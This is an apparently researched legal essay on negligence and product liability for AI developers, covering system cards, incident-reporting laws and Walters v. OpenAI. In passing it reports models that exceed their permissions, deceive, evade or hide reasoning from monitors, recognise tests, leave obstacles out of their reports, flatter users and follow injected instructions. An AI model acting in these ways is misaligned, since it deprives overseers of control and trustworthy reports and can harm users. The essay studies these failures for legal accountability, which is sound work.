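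Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter harms this large, and proposes adding punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If releasing the system also created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk was $2 billion, so each victim would receive a further $20 million. But punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and a jury would probably struggle to distinguish a 0.2 per cent risk from a 0.02 per cent one. For the scheme to work, near misses would also have to be much more common than catastrophes. Strange inputs might produce some near misses by revealing dangerous behaviour that normal tests missed, but a mistake about bleach, for example, would rarely be evidence of a trillion-dollar risk.

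Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, takes a middle position on strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not at fault. Whether it should apply depends on what kind of risk remains after the company has taken care, and on who can reduce or insure that risk. AI financial advisers are unsuitable because a market crash hurts all their customers at once, and neither they nor an insurer can control it. Poisonings from bad household advice look more suitable because they happen one at a time, an insurer could estimate their cost from past claims, and the developer is best able to prevent them.

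### What California's AB 316 bars and what it allows

California has made a much smaller change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Civil Code section 1714.46).

Legislators were thinking partly of strange inputs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the vote, warns that automated systems can make critical errors when they meet "edge cases or adversarial inputs". The committee found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the AI, but it did find that Air Canada had tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.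 A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

AB 316 could matter more as models act with less supervision. Without it, a developer might try to escape liability by comparing its agent to an independent person whose unexpected decision was an intervening act. The law bars that defense but does not create a new claim. The plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

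TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read an earlier draft of the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The legislature amended the bill on 2 September 2025, and the final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

In the cleaning-products case, the developer could not tell a California jury that the assistant was to blame because it had decided by itself to recommend the mixture. The developer could still argue that no competent developer would have expected that recommendation in reply to such a message. An engineer could give much the same evidence for either argument, so judges will have to pay attention to what the developer asks the jury to conclude from it.

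The argument about foreseeability will help the developer more against a negligence claim than under California's risk-benefit test for defective designs, which allows hindsight.

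## What developers publish about known failures

In California, a developer can still argue that no competent developer would have expected a particular failure. That argument is harder to make if the developer has already described the failure publicly. The most detailed descriptions are in the system cards that companies publish with their models, but descriptions can also appear in incident reports, outside tests and legally required filings.

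### Two system cards compared

Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards within two days of each other in September 2026. OpenAI's card covers GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's covers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has extra safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for approved organisations, has fewer. The table uses Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the Astra card.

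| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes named | Harmful answers, believing false claims of authority, working around safeguards, stating falsehoods when told to | Harmful answers, following hidden instructions, exceeding authorised tasks, evading monitoring |
| Inputs tested | Single requests, longer conversations, attacks on agents, staff's own use | Difficult conversations from real use, attacks written by other models, more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
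| Rates | Workarounds of safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored internal responses | Resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor |
| What improved | Fewer ignored constraints and false claims of finished work | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in coding tasks, better scores in all six categories for users under 18 |
| What remained or got worse | Somewhat more bad answers to single harmful requests, less honesty under pressure | Better able to hide its reasoning from monitors |
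| Missing from the summary | Whether ordinary advice keeps its safety warnings in dialect or odd formats | The same |

GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on hidden instructions fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, but an agent that met 10,000 such attacks would still follow about 21 of them. The attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and criminals may succeed more or less often.

Most of the published scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get a dangerous answer. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark from conversations that its models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also ran those tests without the additional safeguards used in the public product. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos rather than Fable. The results on subjects such as self-harm probably apply to both, because Fable's extra safeguards mostly concern other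 subjects.

Choosing tests this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on a random 100 of the same 1,000 conversations. If the developer builds a benchmark from the 100 that the older model failed, the older model scores zero and the newer one about 90 per cent. Real failures are not random, so the effect is usually smaller. OpenAI acknowledges this problem for its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Attackers wrote those prompts against earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. To check whether the improvement was real, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training.

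The user in the cleaning-products example would learn little about their own case from either company's summary. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but its card lists the two multilingual tests under capabilities rather than safety. The card has roughly 210 pages, of which 18 cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias, and 31 cover the catastrophic risks that Anthropic tracks under its own policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also concentrates on catastrophic harm.

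Some fixes protect only some of a model's users. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A deployer that builds its own product on the model normally writes its own system prompt, so its product could still have the weakness. Anthropic's report at least gives the deployer a reason to test for it.

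### The November models and Google's approach

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new card on an exercise in which experts used the model for biology research. The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant research and overestimating an idea's originality. A description this general is hard to use in court because it does not identify the inputs that cause the failure or a precaution that would prevent it.

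OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reports its new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI also found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers this change only a partial fix but credits OpenAI for reporting the problem plainly.

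GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, every rate in its card will look too good. Mowshowitz predicts that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but even occasional recognition makes a test that finds no failures less reassuring.

Google has tended to publish less. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave content-safety test results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A percentage change can show that a model has got worse at something, but not whether it fails once in ten questions or once in 10,000. A plaintiff trying to prove P in the Hand formula would need the underlying rate.

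Companies also revise their cards. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced, and added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. Anyone who wants to know what a developer had disclosed by the day of an injury needs the version that was current that day.

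### Failures found before release

Some failures never reach the public. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. The biosecurity organisation received access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the model then refused every such request, even without the filters. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused all along, so the weakness was only in a second layer of protection.

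That repair took about a week, which suggests that a developer can fix some weaknesses quickly once a tester finds them. However, training a model to refuse a well-defined kind of request may be easier than making its warnings reliable in every dialect.

OpenAI had already withheld an entire model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

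The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even an expensive one. It also means that the company has seen these failure modes in a model closely related to the ones it sells. If a later model deceives a user and causes an injury, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected deception. It could still argue that the later model had passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

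### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that broke its own rules after many more messages.

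OpenAI's statement is unusually specific because it links a failure to a kind of input anyone can recognise. It came too late to prove what OpenAI knew when Adam was using ChatGPT, but the phrase "we have learned over time" suggests that the company had known for a while.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that this work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. Between the August and October versions, the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's benchmark rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent for mental health and from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Unacceptable answers about mental health fell by about 90 per cent, more than the company's broader estimate, which the choice of difficult test conversations may partly explain.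 OpenAI also reported in October that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

Progress since then has been uneven. In December 2025 OpenAI published these scores for two later pairs of models. The "instant" versions answer quickly, and the "thinking" versions reason first:

| Share of acceptable answers | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
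|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, instant | 88.3% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.1, thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.2, instant | 99.5% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 91.5% | 95.5% | 96.3% |

A user in distress could get noticeably worse answers from GPT-5.1 by choosing the version that reasons before answering. Developers can't assume that a fix in one model will carry over to the next, or even to another version of the same model.

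The tests now cover longer exchanges. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It also tested a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations, and reported large improvements. OpenAI then released a public benchmark in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), because most existing tests focused on emergencies. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. The October card for two other models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes that benchmark and another in which simulated users deliberately make the conversation difficult.

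Anthropic has also reported progress. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, 94 per cent of the model's responses in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm were appropriate, up from 64 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, the programs that mark the answers, so it is unclear how much the model itself improved.

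Outside testers largely confirm that the models are better. The research organisation Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in creative writing or roleplay. OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make the conversations realistic, and Transluce had special access to study how the public apps differ from the versions most testers use.

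Those conversations averaged about 20 messages, while Soelberg and Lines talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. The results are therefore good evidence about the first evening of a crisis but weaker evidence about later weeks. Developers are better placed to study very long conversations because they have access to real ones.

### Outside tests, post-mortems and public databases

A company's comparisons with its own earlier models can also hide a remaining problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of its tests for users under 18. A month later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings could be correct, since a product can improve in every category and still fall short of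 what a jury would consider safe enough.

Reports written after an incident are often more revealing than system cards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that OpenAI released the update because its measurements and user trials looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy. A plaintiff usually needs to identify a missing precaution, and the report describes one, although the update came after most of the conversations in the Lines suit.

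An incident can also lead to a new test. After one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing and began checking whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without the public product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. From then on, a competent developer of agents would be expected to know about this failure mode, even if it had not had a similar incident itself.

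Usage policies list the uses a developer forbids, such as planning self-harm with a chatbot, but contain little about how the model fails when people use it properly.

Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to find weaknesses. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public may not learn what they found. The programme rewarded deliberate attacks with potentially catastrophic uses, so it would not have paid someone for noticing that a model leaves out warnings about bleach when users write in dialect.

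Public databases collect some of the failures that companies do not publish. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm, mostly from the press, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. These databases can show that a type of failure was publicly known by a certain date, but not how common it is, because journalists report the most striking cases and nobody counts the conversations that went well. The editors also usually can't see the full chat logs.

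### What the law requires developers to report

Until recently, developers decided for themselves what to publish. Three laws now require some of them to keep records and report incidents:

| Law | Developers covered | In force | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Serious incidents, including one death or serious harm to one person's health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
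| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, mostly linked to catastrophic risk or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similarly powerful models | January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

The two American laws would not cover the cleaning-products case. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in particular ways, such as through help with making a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even a thousand separate poisonings a year would not qualify. The law does cover a single injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised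 access to its weights, but bad household advice from an assistant does not count as loss of control in that sense.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, a delay that would now be difficult to justify. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available, so it did not require OpenAI to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

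The European rules are broader on incidents than on testing. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers to assess four main risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That list would not require a developer to test, for example, how its model answers cleaning questions written in dialect.

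If the user nearly died, however, the developer would probably have to report it. Under the code, once a signatory has good reason to suspect that its model was involved, it has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, then a final report within 60 days. It must also look for incidents, for example in news reports and research, and make it easy for users and deployers to report them.

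These reports are not automatically public, so another developer might never learn about the failure. California also keeps individual incident reports confidential, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it uses one compliance framework for SB 53, the EU code and similar rules, which may explain why catastrophic risks take up so much of the card. A narrower California law, SB 243, deals with more ordinary harm. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, though this count does not show how often a chatbot failed to make a referral.

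### How drug makers report side effects

Medicine has had to deal with the same problem for much longer. A company tests a drug on a few thousand people, then sells it to millions, some of whom have unusual conditions or take unusual combinations of medicines. Rare side effects often appear only after the drug is on sale. American law therefore requires the maker to keep collecting reports:

1. **Someone notices a problem.** Doctors and patients can report it to the maker or directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For them, reporting is usually voluntary.
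2. **The maker decides whether it is serious and unexpected.** Death, a life-threatening reaction or a stay in hospital counts as serious. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or if it is more severe or specific than the label suggests.
3. **The maker reports it to the FDA.** It has 15 days for a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, even if it doubts that the drug was the cause. It reports most other reactions every three months for the first three years, then once a year.
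4. **The maker investigates.** It must send any important new information within another 15 days.
5. **The FDA looks for patterns.** It compares reports from all makers and puts much of the data in a public database.
6. **The FDA or the maker acts.** The maker can strengthen its warnings. If the FDA asks it to change the label because of new safety information, it has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. The FDA can also restrict a drug or start proceedings to withdraw it.

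If AI developers had to follow the same steps, a hospital could report that a patient had inhaled toxic gas after following an assistant's advice. The developer would have 15 days to report the case, even if it suspected that the patient had misread the answer. If its system card already said that the assistant can omit warnings when a question is in dialect, the case would count as expected and could wait for the next periodic report. Because the deadline would depend on what the card contained, the regulator would have a reason to check whether cards were complete.

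A similar system would be harder to run for AI in some ways. A doctor routinely asks what medicines a patient takes, but may not ask what a chatbot advised. A model's answer, unlike the contents of a drug packet, changes with the conversation, so a useful report would have to include private messages. A large developer with a billion users would also receive many complaints about harm it did not cause.

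In other ways, AI failures would be easier to track than drug side effects. The FDA rarely knows exactly how many people took a drug, and a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that about 94 per cent of side effects went unreported in the typical study. An AI developer can count the relevant conversations and search them for similar answers. After one report about bleach, it could look for every case in which the assistant had recommended the same mixture, whereas a drug maker has to wait for other patients to report side effects.

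The EU's rules come closest to this system because they cover a single serious injury and set similar deadlines. But they have no equivalent of the label that determines which reactions are unexpected, and no public database where developers could learn from each other's reports. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require the developer to tell anyone about the user with asthma.

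## What a recorded failure proves in court

Suppose the developer in the cleaning-products case had found the weakness before the injury and disclosed in its system card that safety warnings are less reliable when users write in dialect. The user might show the jury that disclosure as proof that the developer knew of the risk, while the developer might present it as a warning or as evidence of careful testing.

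### Three uses of one sentence

Lawyers call proof of knowledge "notice". The sentence establishes what the developer knew when it published the card, so the user doesn't need an expert to explain what reasonable testing would have revealed. It does not prove carelessness, so the user must still name a precaution that was worth its cost. The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* won even though it knew that balls left the ground.

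A statement in a system card works as a warning only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A person cleaning a bathroom will not read a 200-page system card, but a supermarket that builds a meal planner on the model might. If the supermarket ignored a clear statement about dialect, a court could shift some of the blame to it.

The sentence can serve as evidence of care because it suggests that the developer looked for weaknesses and reported them honestly. OpenAI makes a similar argument in *Raine*. In its answer to the complaint, quoted by Ramakrishnan, it says that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further in *Operational Agency*, proposing that courts treat an AI system's built-in safeguards as evidence of its makers' care. But a good score helps the developer only if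 the tests covered the kind of failure that occurred. If a test found a weakness, the jury will also want to know what the developer did about it.

Plaintiffs can also use a company's own standards against it. In a suit over a fatal overdose, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's personalised drug advice contradicted OpenAI's own safety metrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Och (2026) warns companies in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs may present internal policies and ambitious public statements as the standard of care. A company can set itself a higher standard than the law requires, so breaking its own rule is not automatically negligent, though a jury can easily understand such a breach.

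Under the rules of evidence, a user who sues can normally quote the developer's statements against it, but the developer generally can't use its own earlier statements to prove that they are true. To show that the tests happened as described, the developer would usually need a witness, whom the user's lawyer could then question.

### Why a warning may not be enough

Under the Restatement's volume on product liability, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so, rather than leave a significant risk and warn about it. People overlook warnings, forget them or misjudge the danger, and bystanders may never see them. The Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a warning label on the tyre, and the tyre exploded. He won because a safer design was available.

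Negligence law can lead to the same result. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet drug case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum, from a warning to a stronger warning to taking the product off the market.

The sentence in the system card could therefore hurt the developer's case if an automatic check on the assistant's answers would have been cheap. The user would argue that the developer knew of the danger and chose to describe it instead of fixing it. But if every known fix would have made the assistant much worse, a prominent warning might be all the law required.

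### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In a defamation case, a Georgia court considered both disclaimers and the developer's general knowledge of errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the facts. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it could not use the internet or open files.

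Riehl kept trying the link, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary anyway. It falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters later described the output as an account of a non-existent case called *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Riehl, who had a copy of the real complaint and sat on the foundation's board, worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

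Walters sued OpenAI the following month. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, for three separate reasons.

The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link and that its information ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit began.

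Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce false statements. Judge Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). A developer would then be liable for a mistake no matter how much care it had taken. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

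As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that he needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known this particular output was probably false. General knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough.

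The third reason was that Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

### How far the ruling applies to physical injury

The decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. Its reasoning about disclaimers also fits defamation much better than poisoning. A false accusation does little damage to someone's reputation if its only reader doesn't believe it, but the user with asthma believed the cleaning advice and acted on it. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) suggests that even in defamation cases, disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI more.

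OpenAI's arguments in the case would be risky in an injury suit. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company called the information Riehl received "obviously erroneous", which helped to show that nobody would believe it. If someone had followed an assistant's answer and been poisoned, calling that answer obviously erroneous would support an inference that the product had malfunctioned.

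Knowing that a product sometimes fails does not make it negligent to sell it, so Judge Cason's point about general knowledge applies beyond this case. But Walters may have lost because of what he failed to prove. ChatGPT had correctly refused to summarise the link at first, so OpenAI could perhaps have tested whether it kept refusing when a user asked again. A future plaintiff with expert evidence that such a test was normal or cheap would have a better claim than Walters did.

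The actual-malice standard protects speech about public figures and does not apply to ordinary claims for physical injury. Many of those claims also rely on product liability, so those plaintiffs don't have to prove how a reasonable publisher behaves. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) notes this reliance on product liability in the coordinated suits.

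The court's reliance on industry practice is less convincing. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is large enough to essentially set the industry standard, so it will usually meet that standard, while smaller companies may struggle to. In an ordinary negligence case, the user could cite the tugboat decision, in which following common practice did not excuse the owner.

### Four states of knowledge

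What a document proves depends on how closely it matches the failure. In the cleaning-products case, the developer could have been in any of four positions.

#### The developer had recorded the exact failure

Suppose one of the developer's employees typed almost the same message in May, saw the dangerous answer and filed a report before the user was poisoned in August. The developer could no longer argue that the failure was unforeseeable, however narrowly a court described it. If the developer could have fixed the failure cheaply, the user would have strong evidence of breach.

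That evidence could also make causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan describes *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court let a factfinder infer that negligent conduct caused an accident if the conduct was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. The user might also seek punitive damages for conscious disregard of a known danger.

The developer's best answer is that it had worse problems to fix. If it had 4,000 open reports and could deal with 50 a week, clearing them would take 80 weeks. Leaving this one for three months might be reasonable if the developer was handling the most dangerous reports first, but would be much harder to defend if it had ranked them by how many customers complained.

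A record that no employee has read is more ambiguous evidence. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a suit over delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced, the plaintiff alleges that the company had specific information about the danger and "chose not to intervene", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. If that information was only an automatic flag, OpenAI could deny that anyone made such a choice. The plaintiff would reply that a company that builds a system to detect danger should respond when the system detects it.

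#### Outsiders had published it

If researchers had described the failure in a paper in March, the user could rely on constructive knowledge without having to prove that anyone at the company read it. An email from the researchers to the developer would help the user more, because it would be evidence of actual knowledge from the day it arrived.

The developer might answer that the paper concerned a different model, that its own staff could not reproduce the result, or that a few weeks was too little time to fix the problem. The first argument would be weak if the developer never checked its own model, because testing a published prompt takes minutes.

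#### The developer knew only the class of failure

Many cases about strange inputs will probably involve two known problems that nobody has seen happen together. For example, a developer may know that odd phrasing can weaken safety training and that assistants sometimes give dangerous household advice, but nobody has seen the first lead to the second. Och expects plaintiffs to cite widely recognised categories of AI risk as evidence that the general type of harm was foreseeable, even if the precise outcome was not.

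The developer would cite *Walters* and argue that knowing about a category of failure is not negligence. The strength of the user's reply depends on how narrow the category is. A developer who knows only that models make false statements has no particular precaution to take beyond general efforts to improve accuracy, but one who knows that assistants sometimes recommend mixing bleach with other products could add an automatic check for those mixtures. The developer could still win by showing that it had a reasonable check and that this answer got past it.

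#### Nobody knew of anything like it

Without any record of the failure or published warning about it, a negligence claim depends on showing that reasonable tests would have found it. If such tests would have missed it, the user would do better to argue that the assistant was less safe than consumers expect, or to rely on the malfunction doctrine. The developer would answer that it searched competently and found nothing, but it would need test records to support this, because a lack of recorded failures may only mean that nobody tested for them.

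Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The defendants he studied claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks arguing impossibility would invite punitive damages, because the company would be admitting that it released something it could not make safe. That is plausible if the company knew the remaining risk was substantial, but it is hard to see what the company consciously disregarded if the danger was new.

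### Internal records and later fixes

A plaintiff usually learns which of these positions applies through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The user's lawyer could request test results, bug reports, staff messages and earlier complaints, and question employees under oath. A judge can refuse requests out of proportion to the case. A company can withhold confidential legal advice, but it usually can't hide an ordinary test result by sending a copy to a lawyer. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable.

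Courts often let companies keep the material they hand over out of public view, but sometimes the material is unsealed later. In *Walters*, a legal clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal parts of the record, and neither side objected. In its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the court found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. Once a record becomes public, other developers may have constructive knowledge of its contents.

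When a developer repairs its model after an injury, the U.S. Code's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* bars a plaintiff in federal court from using the repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly to avoid discouraging repairs, and partly because a later improvement doesn't prove that the earlier product was unreasonable. The plaintiff may use the repair for other purposes, including to show that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes it, for example by telling the jury that nothing could have been done.

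The date of the injury matters because developers update their models often. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains that a 1997 amendment clarified that the federal rule does not exclude evidence of measures taken before the injury. Suppose a developer adds a chemical check in October. A user injured in August generally can't cite the check as proof of negligence, but a user injured in December, when the check failed or was switched off, can.

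States differ on when later safety measures can be used as evidence against a manufacturer. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the state's rule excluding such evidence does not apply to strict product liability. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could therefore try to use OpenAI's later safety improvements as evidence of a design defect. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. A message telling subscribers that warnings can disappear in dialect might qualify, but a system card is a weaker candidate because it isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

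McQuillan (2023) notes in *Limiting Limited Liability* that the federal rule does not define the measures it covers, and that judges have disagreed on whether a report on what went wrong counts as one. Several federal appeals courts have admitted post-accident investigations as evidence but excluded the repairs that followed. On that approach, a plaintiff could use OpenAI's published account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but not the changes the company made as a result.

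### Does liability discourage developers from looking?

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their products, which market pressure already discourages them from publicizing. A company that investigates a danger can point to its diligence, but it also creates evidence that its product causes harm and that it knew, which can lead to punitive damages. He considers this especially worrying for AI because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks.

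Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weakness injures ten users a year, at an average cost of $500,000 each. If the developer doesn't investigate, it pays $500,000 a year, because only one user wins compensation and the others can't prove what it should have known. If it investigates, it will have to spend $1 million a year on a check that prevents eight of the injuries. One of the two remaining victims then wins by using the company's records, which brings the total to $1.5 million. The developer therefore saves $1 million a year by not investigating, even though the check would prevent $4 million of harm.

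Constructive knowledge is supposed to remove that advantage. If all ten victims could prove what reasonable testing would have shown, a developer that stayed ignorant would pay $5 million, compared with $2 million if it had investigated and both remaining victims had won. If just one of those two won, staying ignorant would be cheaper only if fewer than three of the original ten won compensation. The doctrine has less effect on punitive damages, which usually require more than a finding that the company should have known.

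A frank system card can hurt a developer's reputation, but concealment can hurt it more when it comes out in court. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the damages do. The California court in *Ault* similarly doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits and a damaged public image by leaving a product unimproved, just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury. That reasoning is strongest after an accident has revealed the danger, and weaker when a company is deciding whether to look for a danger that nobody has noticed.

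OpenAI and Anthropic publish many unflattering results in their system cards, which does not fit the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument. But outsiders can't count the tests that a company decided not to run. The law may also influence what kind of statement a company prefers to publish. AEI praises *Walters* for rewarding companies that warn users about errors, yet the disclaimers in that case were general. A precise description of a failure would help users and deployers far more than a general disclaimer, but it would also give a plaintiff far stronger evidence of notice.

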